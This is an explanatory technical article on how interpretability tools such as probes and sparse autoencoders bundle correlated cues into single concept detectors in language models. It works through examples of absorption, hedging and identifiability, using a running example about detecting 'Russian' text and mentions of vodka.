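# How correlated cues get bundled into single concept detectors in language models

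## What a concept detector is and what it means to bundle cues

A concept detector is a unit or direction inside a language model whose activity researchers read as a sign that a particular concept is present in the text. Researchers have found detectors for famous people, cities, programming errors and languages, and use them to inspect models, control them and check them for bias. Many of these detectors bundle cues, meaning that they respond both to the concept and to things that are only correlated with it. For example, a detector for "Russian" may respond to a sentence written in Russian, but also to a Moscow address or to mentions of vodka or the Soviet era.

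Bundling matters because people rely on detectors to adjust and audit models. An engineer who turns down a "Russian" detector to stop a model replying in the wrong language may also change what the model writes about Soviet history. If an auditor uses the same detector to check whether a model has guessed a user's nationality, the detector may be active only because the user mentioned liking vodka.

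### The basic tools

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It has a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Information flows only forward through the text (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026, *Steering LLMs?*), so the activation at one word can depend on earlier words but not on later ones. In the message "I live in Almaty and text my friends in Russian", no activation at "Almaty" can depend on "Russian".

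A neuron is one hidden unit in the feed-forward (MLP) part of a layer, and it produces a single number for each token. If that number is high on Russian text and near zero elsewhere, a researcher might call the unit a "Russian" neuron. Most neurons are less selective. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports an inspection of 50 random neurons in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which typically became active in several unrelated contexts.

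Because a concept may be spread over many neurons, researchers also look for directions. A direction is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the products gives a score, and Russian text scores high on a "Russian" direction. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) points to a large body of evidence that models represent concepts as directions, though Jørgensen and Hansen note that the idea is still somewhat contested.

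A probe is a simple classifier that finds a direction from labelled examples. The researcher collects activations z from texts labelled "Russian" and texts labelled "not Russian", then fits weights v and an offset b so that v · z + b is positive on the Russian texts and negative on the others. The examples are the probe's only information about what the label means.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned parts, called latents, out of many thousands or millions. For an activation x, an encoder computes how active latent i is, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the active latents:

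fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and dᵢ is the direction that belongs to latent i. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the total activity of the latents, so most latents stay at zero on any given token. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and on average fewer than 300 were active at once. After training, a person or another language model looks at the texts on which a latent is active and gives it a label such as "Russian". Jørgensen and Hansen therefore treat an SAE as a set of probes without known labels. Many papers call latents "features", but *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses "feature" only for the true concept the model operates on and "latent" for the learned direction that may encode it. The distinction is useful because a latent may not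 match a feature.

Steering means changing an activation along a direction or latent to change the output. When Templeton and colleagues held a Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Steering with a "Russian" latent could make a model answer in Russian, bring up Russia in English, or both. A latent's effect on the output may not exactly match what it responds to, because an SAE reads the activation with one set of weights (wᵢ) and writes it with another (dᵢ). In ablation, the researcher instead sets a neuron, latent or direction to zero and observes how the model's behavior changes.

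### Three kinds of cue

A cue is anything in a text that raises the probability that a concept applies. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, formalizes this by treating an attribute a as correlated with a label y when P(y | a) ≠ P(y). Many kinds of cue fit this definition, so it helps to sort them by how they connect to the concept.

Some cues make the concept apply. For example, a sentence made of Russian words is in Russian, whoever wrote it. Other cues are good evidence. Most people with a Moscow address are Russian citizens, though some are foreign students or diplomats. A third kind of cue is a stereotyped or historical association, such as vodka or the Soviet era. These cues may make it slightly more likely that someone is Russian, but much of their association with Russians comes from how people write about Russians rather than from how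 reliably the cues identify one. The difference between evidence and association is one of degree.

The sorting also depends on whether "Russian" means a language, a nationality, an ethnicity or a culture. These are four different concepts, and a person can fit one without fitting the others. In Kazakhstan's 2021 census, 83.7% of the population could speak Russian, while the country's Bureau of National Statistics put ethnic Russians at 14.4% of the population at the start of 2025. A typical Russian speaker in Almaty is therefore neither a Russian citizen nor an ethnic Russian. Conversely, about 150,000 Kazakhs live in Russia's Astrakhan region, and many of them have a Russian passport and speak Kazakh with their family.

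Even a person's ethnic label can change. Kazakhstan's census records the ethnicity people report, and an analysis by Eurasian Research found that the number of people calling themselves Russian fell by 21% between 2009 and 2021, while the number calling themselves Ukrainian rose by 18.3% and German by 26%. The analysis suggests that people of mixed background changed their answer. The labels in a dataset for a "Russian ethnicity" probe have the same uncertainty.

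| Cue in the text | Language | Nationality | Ethnicity | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence in Russian | Makes it apply | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence |
| A Russian passport | Evidence | Makes it apply | Evidence | Evidence |
| A Moscow address | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence |
| Vodka, the Soviet era | Association | Association | Association | Arguably part of the concept |

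A detector that responds to vodka in an English sentence may be working as labeled if the label is Russian culture, but not if it is the Russian language. The difference has practical consequences. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, a fault that *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) traced to malformed training data.

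### What counts as bundling

The ideal against which to measure a detector appears in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), which defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. A bundled detector departs from this ideal in a specific way. Take a concept c and a cue k. The detector bundles them if two things are true:

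- the cue is correlated with the concept, so that P(c | k) > P(c);
- the detector's activity still depends on k when the text has already settled whether c applies.

Suppose a writer says they are Norwegian and know no Russian. One version of their message mentions vodka and the other mentions gin. If a "Russian nationality" detector is more active on the vodka version, it is bundling vodka with Russian nationality. This test can't be used for cues that make the concept apply. For example, it can't test whether a "Russian language" detector bundles Russian sentences, because adding them to a text means the text does contain Russian.

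Polysemanticity resembles bundling but fails the correlation condition, because a polysemantic unit responds to several things that seem unrelated. The title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) gives an example: the two words share some letters, but coffins are not a sign of coffee. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), superposition leads to interference between concepts and to neurons that respond to several concepts. In bundling, the things that share a detector are related in some way. For example, Templeton and colleagues found latents for famous individuals that were active on descriptions of the person and on relevant historical context.

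A detector that tracks uncertain evidence correctly is harder to tell from a bundled one, because it also responds to cues. The two differ in how much they respond and when they stop. As a rough example, ethnic Russians were 15.5% of Kazakhstan's population in the 2021 census figures. Even if all of them speak Russian, they make up at most 15.5 / 83.7, or about 18.5%, of the country's Russian speakers. Learning that someone from Kazakhstan writes in Russian should therefore raise the estimated probability that they are ethnically Russian by about three percentage points. A correct detector for Russian ethnicity would barely rise, and once the writer says they are Kazakh, further Russian sentences should add nothing. A detector that rises sharply at the first Russian sentence and stays high after that statement is bundling language with ethnicity.

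The label may also be wrong. If a latent responds to Russian, Polish and Bulgarian text but a researcher has seen only the Russian examples, the researcher may label it "Russian" when it actually detects Slavic languages. Jørgensen and Hansen cite earlier work in which the apparent meaning of a neuron varied with the dataset used to examine it. Testing the latent on new kinds of text will usually expose the error, because a better label will then account for all the responses.

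In practice, several of these explanations can fit the same observation. Templeton and colleagues saw their Golden Gate Bridge latent respond weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. They suggested that the strength of the response could express confidence, the latent could cover related ideas, the SAE could be separating concepts imperfectly, other directions could be interfering, or their description of the latent could be slightly off. They did not settle which was right, but they found that strong responses matched the label well and argued that these matter most for behaviour.

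### Where a mixture can arise

When a detector bundles cues, the mixture can arise in the language model, in the tool used to read the model, or in the examples a researcher used to find the detector.

If the model itself mixes vodka with Russian nationality, its later layers use the mixture. Researchers should then find the same combination with different tools, with SAEs of different sizes and with carefully balanced examples, and they should struggle to find a direction that carries one without the other. A single latent is weak evidence that the model mixes the two. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that individual latents can be unstable across independently trained SAEs while the wider subspace they occupy stays reproducible.

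Tools can also create mixtures that are not in the language model. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) demonstrates this in a toy model, where the true concepts are known in advance. One concept was positively correlated with four others. When the SAE had to use fewer active latents than there were active concepts, the latents for those four each took on a component of the first concept, even though the concepts were separate in the underlying data. Reversing the correlation reversed the sign of the component. This is a form of hedging, where a latent mixes in part of a correlated concept because the SAE has too few latents to represent both. The opposite distortion is absorption, where a specialised latent takes over part of a general one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for numerical quantities that stops responding to dates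 once a latent for dates exists. Probes have a related weakness. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) recalls the classic statistical result that the Lasso, a method for selecting a few predictive variables, chooses arbitrarily among correlated ones. Researchers can recognise a tool-made mixture because it changes when they change the tool's size, sparsity or random starting point but keep the language model the same.

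The choice of examples can cause the same problem. If every "Russian" text in a probe's training set is about Soviet history and every other text is about gardening, the probe can succeed by detecting history. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured the extent of this problem in an image model, using 148 everyday concepts. They first trained an ordinary probe for a concept such as "horse". They then trained a second probe, using as positive examples images without horses that the first had wrongly classified as horses. Although the second probes were trained without any images of the real concept, they averaged 74% accuracy at recognising it, against 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The directions of the ordinary and second probes were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical), compared with 0.44 between the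 probes for "sink" and "toilet".

The result shows that accuracy is a poor guide to what a probe has learned, but it probably overstates how much of an ordinary probe is spurious. The first probe chose the second probe's training images, which makes the two probes somewhat similar from the start, and an image mistaken for a horse may show a cow that shares part of the concept. For text, we can check a probe by retraining it on better examples, such as Russian texts about gardening and English texts about the Soviet Union. If the retrained probe no longer responds to Soviet history, the original examples caused that response.

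Bundling in a single detector can have more than one source. For example, a small SAE or an unbalanced dataset may make mild mixing of cues in the model look much stronger than it is.

### The ladder of evidence

Claims about bundling differ in how much they assert, and each stronger claim needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **The detector fires on a cue.** The "Russian" latent is active when a text mentions vodka.
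2. **The cue moves the model's estimate.** Adding vodka to a message makes the model assign a higher probability to the writer being Russian.
3. **Changing the detector changes outputs.** Steering or ablating the latent alters what the model writes or decides.

A correlation across many texts is not enough to establish the lowest rung, because vodka often appears alongside other signs of Russia. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) make this point about image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, so they compare pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute. They found that larger SAEs matched human labels better in ordinary statistics but tended to respond less appropriately to these controlled changes. The equivalent in text is to swap one word and leave the rest unchanged.

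To study the model's estimate, we need to look at its answers as well as its activations. Hu and colleagues distinguish information that a system represents from information that it uses, and cite studies in which models encoded linguistic properties they did not need for their task. *UNMASK* makes a similar distinction for training data, since a trained classifier may rely on only some of the attributes that correlate with a label. A response to "vodka" could be present in the activations without affecting anything, and vodka could also shift the model's estimate without going through the detector.

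Interventions on the detector address that gap but have their own problems. After an ablation, other parts of a model can partly compensate, so a small effect does not prove that the component was unimportant. Steering can make a component seem more important than it is. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a steering vector may activate an unintended correlated feature elsewhere in the model. Hu and colleagues add that showing a component matters is different from showing what it does. If steering a "Russian" latent makes a model mention vodka, the latent may itself represent vodka, or it may represent only Russia, which later layers associate with vodka.

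A more telling experiment combines these kinds of evidence. The researcher adds a mention of vodka to an otherwise neutral message, confirms that the model assigns a higher probability to the writer being Russian, and then holds the "Russian" latent at the value it had without the mention. If the probability falls back, the cue was acting through that detector.

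## Why statistics alone can bind correlated cues together

A small example with invented numbers shows how a correlation in the texts used to build a detector can be enough to cause bundling, and how large the effect can be.

### Two ways to find a direction

Suppose a model's activation for a text is

h = L·u + C·v + noise

L is 1 if the text is in Russian and 0 otherwise. C is 1 if the text mentions vodka and 0 otherwise. The vectors u and v have length 1 and are perpendicular, so the model has one direction for the language and a separate one for vodka. The noise stands for everything else about the text and has the same variance in every direction. Vodka appears in 80% of the Russian texts and 10% of the others. A researcher has equal numbers of Russian and non-Russian texts and wants a detector for Russian.

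The simplest method is the difference in means. The researcher averages the activations of the Russian texts, averages those of the other texts, and subtracts. In a large sample the noise averages out, which leaves

(u + 0.8v) − 0.1v = u + 0.7v

The cosine similarity between this direction and u is 1/√(1 + 0.7²) = 0.82, an angle of about 35 degrees. An English text that mentions vodka scores 0.7 on the detector, not far below the 1.0 of a Russian text that doesn't mention it. More texts of the same kind won't bring the direction closer to u, because 0.7 is the true gap between the two vodka rates, not a sampling error.

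Fisher's discriminant is a more careful method, which also takes account of how much texts vary within each group:

w = (within-group covariance)⁻¹ × (difference in means)

The inverse covariance reduces the weight on any direction along which texts of the same group differ a lot. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that this maximises the variance of the detector's score between groups relative to its variance within them. If both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score separates them better.

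In the example, vodka is an unreliable sign of Russian. Its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 among the Russian texts and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 among the others, which averages to 0.125. If the noise variance is s, the within-group variance is s along u and s + 0.125 along v. Dividing each part of the mean difference by its variance gives

weight on v ÷ weight on u = 0.7 × s / (s + 0.125)

| Noise variance (s) | Weight on vodka, relative to language |
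|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.62 |
| Very large | 0.70 |

When there is little noise, the direct evidence is nearly enough to determine whether a text is in Russian, so the discriminant almost ignores vodka. As noise increases, the direct evidence weakens, vodka becomes a useful cue, and the discriminant approaches the difference in means. We should therefore expect more bundling in detectors for things that writers rarely state outright, such as their nationality, than in detectors for language, which nearly every word reveals.

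A linear detector also has the same weight for vodka in every text. If a researcher fits it to a mixture of clear and unclear texts, that weight will be a compromise between the two, so the detector will respond to vodka even in texts whose language is obvious.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, often more than researchers have examples. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, fitted discriminants to 500 positive and 500 negative activations, each with 4,096 dimensions. For one behaviour that was hard to steer, the two groups overlapped along the difference in means but separated completely along the discriminant. That separation is weak evidence, because in 4,096 dimensions some direction will separate almost any labelling of 1,000 points.

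The usual remedy is to add a constant λ to every variance before inverting the covariance. In the worked example, this is equivalent to adding λ to the noise variance. When the noise variance is 0.01, setting λ to 1 raises the relative weight on vodka from 0.05 to 0.62. Guarding against overfitting in this way can therefore add weight to a cue that the discriminant would otherwise nearly ignore.

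### Reading a concept and writing it

The discriminant looks like the better choice so far, at least on clear texts. But a vector that is good for reading a concept may be poor for writing it into an activation. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains the reason in the context of brain recordings. It distinguishes a filter, a set of weights for extracting a signal, from a pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel of the recording.

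In one example, the first channel records a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. The best filter subtracts the second channel from the first, with weights (1, −1). The brain signal's pattern is (1, 0), because it is present only in the first channel. Reading the filter weights as a map of the brain signal would wrongly place it in both channels, a mistake that could lead a surgeon to cut in the wrong place.

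The same thing happens in a language model if u and v overlap. Suppose their cosine similarity is 0.6, so that mentioning vodka also raises the score along u. As the noise shrinks, Fisher's discriminant approaches u − 0.6v. This direction detects Russian very well because mentioning vodka no longer changes its score. But adding it to an activation removes some vodka as well as adding Russian, so we need to add u instead if we want to add only Russian.

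Haufe and colleagues show how to convert a single filter w into a pattern proportional to Σw, where Σ is the covariance of all the activations. Applied to Fisher's discriminant, this formula gives the difference in means. The conversion removes weights that served only to cancel noise, but in our example it returns u + 0.7v rather than u, because vodka does accompany Russian in these texts and the pattern includes everything that varies with the label. Haufe and colleagues warn that neither filters nor patterns can disentangle correlated components.

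In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared filters and patterns in image-recognition networks. To measure a concept's true direction, they made pairs of images with and without the concept by stamping dates onto photographs of skin lesions, brightening X-rays of hands, and changing the parts of synthetic birds. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the filters were better at separating images with the concept from images without it, but the patterns lay closer to the true direction. The bird images favoured patterns, however, because they chose the other body parts at random, which removes the kind of correlation that produced the 0.7v.

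Sadeghi and Becker found a similar split in three language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions ranging from a regularised discriminant to the difference in means. They tested how well each direction detected and steered truthfulness and sentiment, comparing steering effects when the directions disturbed unrelated text equally. The best directions for detection scored a random text with the concept above a random text without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference in means.

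Steering worked best with directions closer to the difference in means. The direction that best read truthfulness shifted the models' answers only 21–64% as much as the difference in means did. For sentiment, the best reading direction steered about as well as the difference in means, which Sadeghi and Becker attribute largely to using different texts for reading and steering.

These results concern how strongly a direction steers a model, not whether it affects only the intended concept. Steering along u + 0.7v may be the most effective way to make a model write Russian and still make it write about vodka too. Jørgensen and Hansen treat a sparse autoencoder's encoder as the filter and its decoder as the pattern, so by the argument above, a decoder direction can also contain a correlated cue.

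### When more data cannot help

Now change the example so that every Russian text mentions vodka and no other text does. L and C are then always equal, and the activation is

h = L·(u + v) + noise

The data determine the sum u + v but not how to divide it. The language part could be u and the vodka part v, or the reverse, or they could be any other two vectors with the same sum. A million more texts would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not help divide it. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability.

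Even if the underlying factors are independent, methods without labels also can't distinguish them from mixtures of those factors using the data's distribution alone. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) for disentangled representations, in which changing one factor changes only one part of the representation. Any two or more independent continuous factors can be scrambled in infinitely many ways so that every new variable depends on every old one while the overall distribution stays the same.

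If two independent Gaussian variables have equal variance, their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are also independent Gaussian variables with that variance. No method can tell from the data alone which pair generated it, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that this is true even with infinite data.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they could not pick out the good models without labels. The task may still be possible on real data, because the theorem covers arbitrary data and real data may have structure that a method can exploit. But the method then depends on an assumption about that structure. For sparse autoencoders, the assumption is that only a few concepts apply at once.

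Correlation between factors can also make training for the best fit favour bundling them. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves that a generative model that assumes its internal variables are independent can match correlated data perfectly only if it mixes the factors. For example, foot length and body height are correlated, so if such a model has one variable for each trait, it will generate many tall people with tiny feet, who do not appear in the data.

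Their experiments showed the same tendency. In one set of synthetic images, they made object size correlate strongly with viewing angle. The average entanglement score for this pair was 0.38, compared with 0.08 with no imposed correlation. Typically, one internal variable followed size and angle as they rose together, and another captured the remaining difference between them. These were small image models with a built-in assumption of independence, so the scores are weak evidence of how much bundling to expect in a language model.

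### What counterexamples add

In the original example, language and vodka are imperfectly correlated, since one Russian text in five doesn't mention vodka and one in ten of the other texts does. If the researcher labels vodka as well as language, they can compare Russian texts without vodka to other texts without vodka. The difference between those averages is exactly u. Balancing the data so that vodka is equally common in both groups has the same effect, because the 0.7 becomes zero and the ordinary difference in means is u.

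The precision of the estimate depends on how many texts have the rarest combination. With 1,000 texts in each group, the comparison of vodka-free texts uses 200 Russian texts and 900 others. If the vodka rates were 99% and 1% instead, it would use 10 and 990, and the standard error would be about four times as large. A few hundred well-chosen counterexamples can therefore improve the estimate more than a very large number of typical texts.

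Träuble and colleagues needed only 100 labelled images to correct a trained model's variables and reduce the entanglement score for size and angle from 0.38 to 0.17. This was possible because the models had kept the information about both factors and had only mixed it across their axes.

They also trained models on pairs of images that differed in only one factor, without telling the models which one. These models often achieved a perfect score on a standard measure of disentanglement, even though the pairs never broke the correlation. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) provides a theory of when matched pairs and other partial labels guarantee that a model separates the factors. For text, a natural pair would be a Russian passage and its English translation.

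Balancing only deals with cues the researcher thought of. After mentions of vodka are balanced, the Russian texts may still contain more Moscow addresses. Statistics also can't determine which of these correlations matter. Haufe and colleagues point out that data analysis cannot distinguish a natural correlation from one created by poor experimental design. Forcing most of a detector's weights to zero doesn't solve this, because a filter with few nonzero weights can still extract a signal spread over many channels.

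### When using a cue is sound inference

A detector for Russian text may be right to use mentions of vodka, because they are good evidence. If we know for certain that a text mentions vodka, the odds that it is in Russian rise by a factor of eight (0.8 / 0.1).

To measure the benefit in the worked example, we assume Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 and classify a text as Russian if its score is above the midpoint between the two group averages. The table compares a pure language detector, u, with Fisher's discriminant, u + 0.62v.

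| Texts | Correct with u | Correct with Fisher's discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| All texts, original vodka rates | 69% | 73% |
| Russian, with vodka | 69% | 76% |
| Russian, without vodka | 69% | 57% |
| Not Russian, with vodka | 69% | 55% |
| Not Russian, without vodka | 69% | 75% |
| All texts, vodka equally common in both groups | 69% | 66% |
| All texts, vodka rates swapped | 69% | 59% |

Using vodka as a cue improves overall accuracy by about four percentage points. Accuracy rises only on typical texts and falls on atypical ones, meaning Russian texts that don't mention vodka and other texts that do. On these atypical texts, the discriminant is right only slightly more than half the time.

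The last two rows show that if the correlation changes, the discriminant does worse than the detector that ignores vodka. Real correlations vary from place to place. For example, the correlation between speaking Russian and being ethnically Russian is different in Russia and Kazakhstan.

Träuble and colleagues accept that encoding correlations is the right way to match the training data, but they give three reasons to avoid it. A model that separates its factors should perform better when the data change. It can also represent unusual combinations, such as a tall person with small feet. And when one factor is a protected attribute, mixing it with another can make decisions unfair. In their experiments, a measure of unfairness rose with the strength of the correlation.

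Relying on correlated cues is therefore justified only for guessing labels in a population like the one in the training data. A detector that does this well detects texts that are probably Russian. That may be good enough for sorting a large collection of documents, but not for deciding whether a particular person is Russian or for finding a direction that represents only the Russian language.

### Whether concepts add up

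All of these calculations assume that concepts are additive, meaning that a mention of vodka adds the same vector v to a Russian text as to an English one. Researchers can test this with four versions of a passage: Russian and English, each with and without vodka. If the concepts are additive, then apart from noise,

h(Russian, vodka) − h(Russian, no vodka) = h(English, vodka) − h(English, no vodka)

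If the two sides differ by a vector i, the difference in means in the original example becomes u + 0.7v + 0.8i. Balancing the data no longer recovers u. If vodka appears in half of the texts in each group, the result is u + 0.5i, and a different vodka rate would change the coefficient of i. No single "Russian" direction exists in this case, so the difference in means gives an average over contexts.

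Braun's experiments come close to this test. He studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each behaviour, he made 250 pairs of texts that asked the same question but ended in opposite answers. If the behaviour were an additive direction, the difference in activations between the two texts would be about the same for every pair.

For the behaviours that were easiest to steer, the differences mostly pointed the same way. For the hardest ones, they were scattered, and some were perpendicular to the average. Part of the scatter may come from the format, since the paired texts also differed in their answer word or letter, such as "Yes" and "No". But steering was also unreliable, pushing about a third of all test samples away from the intended behaviour. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Braun concludes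 that some concepts are approximately linear directions, but almost certainly not all or even nearly all of them.

Sadeghi and Becker tested the related assumption that a steering vector works only through its component along the difference in means. For truthfulness and sentiment, this assumption predicted which directions would steer well, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 between predicted and measured effects across all six combinations of model and concept. It predicted the size of the effects less accurately. In the model Gemma, for example, the direction near the best truthfulness reader had 0.64 times the effect of the difference in means, almost twice the predicted 0.33. By contrast, for the scattered behaviours in Braun's data, even a perfectly balanced dataset would give a direction that fits few individual texts.

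## Whether the mixture lies in the model or in the tool that reads it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can mix correlated concepts even when they are separate in the data. Researchers study when this happens by training SAEs on artificial activations built from known features.

### Absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of absorption and reproduced it with only four features. Each feature was a unit vector in a 50-dimensional space, perpendicular to the other three, and each activation was the sum of the features present. Feature 0 appeared in 25% of activations, and features 1, 2 and 3 in 5% each. When the features appeared independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all four perfectly.

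Chanin and colleagues then made feature 1 appear only alongside feature 0, but kept its overall frequency at 5%. Many real concepts are related this way. For example, a text that mentions Moscow always mentions a Russian city, but a text can mention a Russian city other than Moscow. The latent for feature 0 then stayed off whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 reconstructed both features. The latents for features 2 and 3 were still correct.

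The cause is the sparsity penalty. Let r stand for "Russian city" and m for "Moscow", so that a text about Moscow has the activation r + m and a text about another Russian city has the activation r. An SAE with two latents can represent these texts in at least two ways:

- The "Russian city" latent writes r and the "Moscow" latent writes m. On the Moscow text both must be active at a strength of 1, so the total activity is 2.
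- The "Moscow" latent writes r + m by itself. The "Russian city" latent reads r − m instead of r, so its score on the Moscow text is 1 − 1 = 0. The total activity is 1.

Both solutions rebuild every activation with zero error. Training favours the one in which the "Russian city" latent stays inactive on Moscow, because its penalty on total activity is lower.

The proof in the paper covers everything between these extremes. Suppose the "Moscow" latent writes m + δr and the "Russian city" latent reads r − δm, where δ is between 0 (no absorption) and 1 (full absorption). The rebuilt activation is still perfect for any δ, and

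average activity = P(other Russian city) + (2 − δ) · P(Moscow)

This falls as δ rises, as long as Moscow is mentioned at all. With the toy experiment's frequencies of 20% and 5%, it drops from 0.30 to 0.25.

The proof assumes no penalty for the "Moscow" latent writing a longer vector. If every latent must write a vector of length 1, as in many SAEs, the "Moscow" latent needs an activity of √2, or about 1.41, to write r + m. That is still less than the total activity of 2 needed without absorption, so absorption still lowers the sparsity penalty.

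Cues rarely imply a concept with certainty, so a further experiment by Chanin and colleagues is more relevant to bundling. They let feature 1 appear without feature 0 in 5% of its occurrences. When both features were present, the latent for feature 0 no longer switched off completely, but its activity fell to 0.67, compared with 1.00 when feature 0 was present alone. A latent for Russian nationality could therefore respond less to a Russian with a Moscow address than to a Russian who gives no address, because the SAE has another latent for Moscow addresses.

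The same thing happens in SAEs trained on real models. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that appeared to detect tokens starting with S but did not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead. Its direction was only slightly aligned with the "starts with S" direction found by a probe (a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's), but it was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much along the probe direction as the main latent does when active.

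Ablating the "short" latent affected the model's answer about the first letter far more than ablating any other latent. The ablation no longer had a significant effect when the part of the latent along the probe's direction was removed first. The model used the first-letter information and a probe could read it, so the gap in the "starts with S" latent came from the SAE.

*A is for Absorption* found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Absorption was more common in wider SAEs, which have more latents, and in sparser ones. The paper's measure probably undercounts absorption, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed feature and cases where the main latent is only weakened.

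Someone using a detector risks concluding that a concept is absent because the detector didn't fire. A "Russian city" latent may respond to dozens of cities and still miss Moscow, the one that texts mention most. The "Moscow" latent also mixes concepts, so steering with it would add the general idea of a Russian city too.

### Hedging

In absorption, the SAE has a latent for each feature. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied what happens when an SAE has fewer latents than features. Their simplest SAE had one latent to represent two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂. Feature f₁ appeared in 25% of activations, and they varied how often f₂ appeared with it.

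| Relation between the features | f₂ when f₁ is present | f₂ when f₁ is absent | What the latent contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | f₁ only |
| Hierarchical | 20% | Never | f₁ plus about a quarter as much f₂ |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | f₁ plus some f₂, unless the sparsity penalty was high |
| Anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | f₁ minus some f₂ |

The hierarchical case shows how the mixing arises. A latent that writes only f₁ is exactly right for the 20% of activations that contain f₁ alone, but it misses f₂ completely in the 5% that contain both. If it writes f₁ + c·f₂ instead, it makes a small error on the common activations and a smaller error than before on the rarer ones. SAEs usually minimise the squared error, which makes a few large errors more expensive than many small ones. If the latent is equally active in both cases, the average squared error is

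0.20 · c² + 0.05 · (1 − c)²

This is lowest at c = 0.2, where it is 0.04, compared with 0.05 for a pure latent. The SAE can do slightly better if the latent also reads some f₂, so that it is more active when both features are present. The best c is then about 0.25, which agrees with the experiment. The latent reads and writes the two features in the same proportion. In absorption, by contrast, the general latent writes the correct direction but reads the wrong one.

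A higher sparsity penalty doesn't help in the hierarchical case. Because f₂ never appears without f₁, the latent can read some f₂ without becoming active on any additional texts.

Vodka and the Russian language are closer to the positively correlated case, since English texts mention vodka too. A "Russian" latent that also responds to mentions of vodka will be active on some English texts, which the penalty discourages. Chanin and colleagues found hedging with a low penalty, but when the penalty was 100 times as high, the latent contained only f₁. They note that the higher penalty has this effect only if the correlation is weak enough.

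Anti-correlation also causes mixing, though less obviously. If texts about Russia rarely mention baseball, a hedging "Russia" latent will include a negative baseball component and become less active whenever baseball comes up. A higher sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this either, because subtracting baseball never makes the latent active on more texts.

With two latents instead of one, the SAE separated both the positively correlated and the anti-correlated features perfectly. So correlation alone was not enough to cause bundling in this setting, even with a low penalty; the SAE also had to be too narrow.

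Nobody knows how many features a real language model has, but Chanin and colleagues think SAEs almost certainly have fewer latents than that. To look for hedging in real models, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. For comparison, they did the same with an unchanged copy, using the same text. If the old latents had been hedging, the new ones should take over some of what was mixed into them, and the old latents' directions should shift as a result. They measured how far the old directions had moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions.

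The experiments on Gemma 2 2B used SAEs with between 128 and 65,536 latents. Hedging was much greater at 4,096 latents and below, and it never fell to zero. One experiment added a single latent, which came to respond to style sheet links in web page code. The old latent that lost the most of this new direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link style sheets. Hedging should affect correlated pairs like this one. The evidence is indirect, though, because the experiment shows only that the old latents moved, and the explanation comes from the toy models.

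### Why changing the width is not enough

Absorption makes a latent fire too rarely, and hedging makes it impure. They also respond to the width of the SAE in opposite ways.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Error in a "Russian city" latent | It misses Moscow | It contains some "Moscow" |
| What drives it | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error |
| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few |
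| Relation between features | One implies the other, or nearly does | Any correlation |
| In a wider SAE | Worse | Better |

Widening an SAE to stop a "Russian" latent from responding to mentions of vodka may therefore produce a purer latent that misses more Russian texts.

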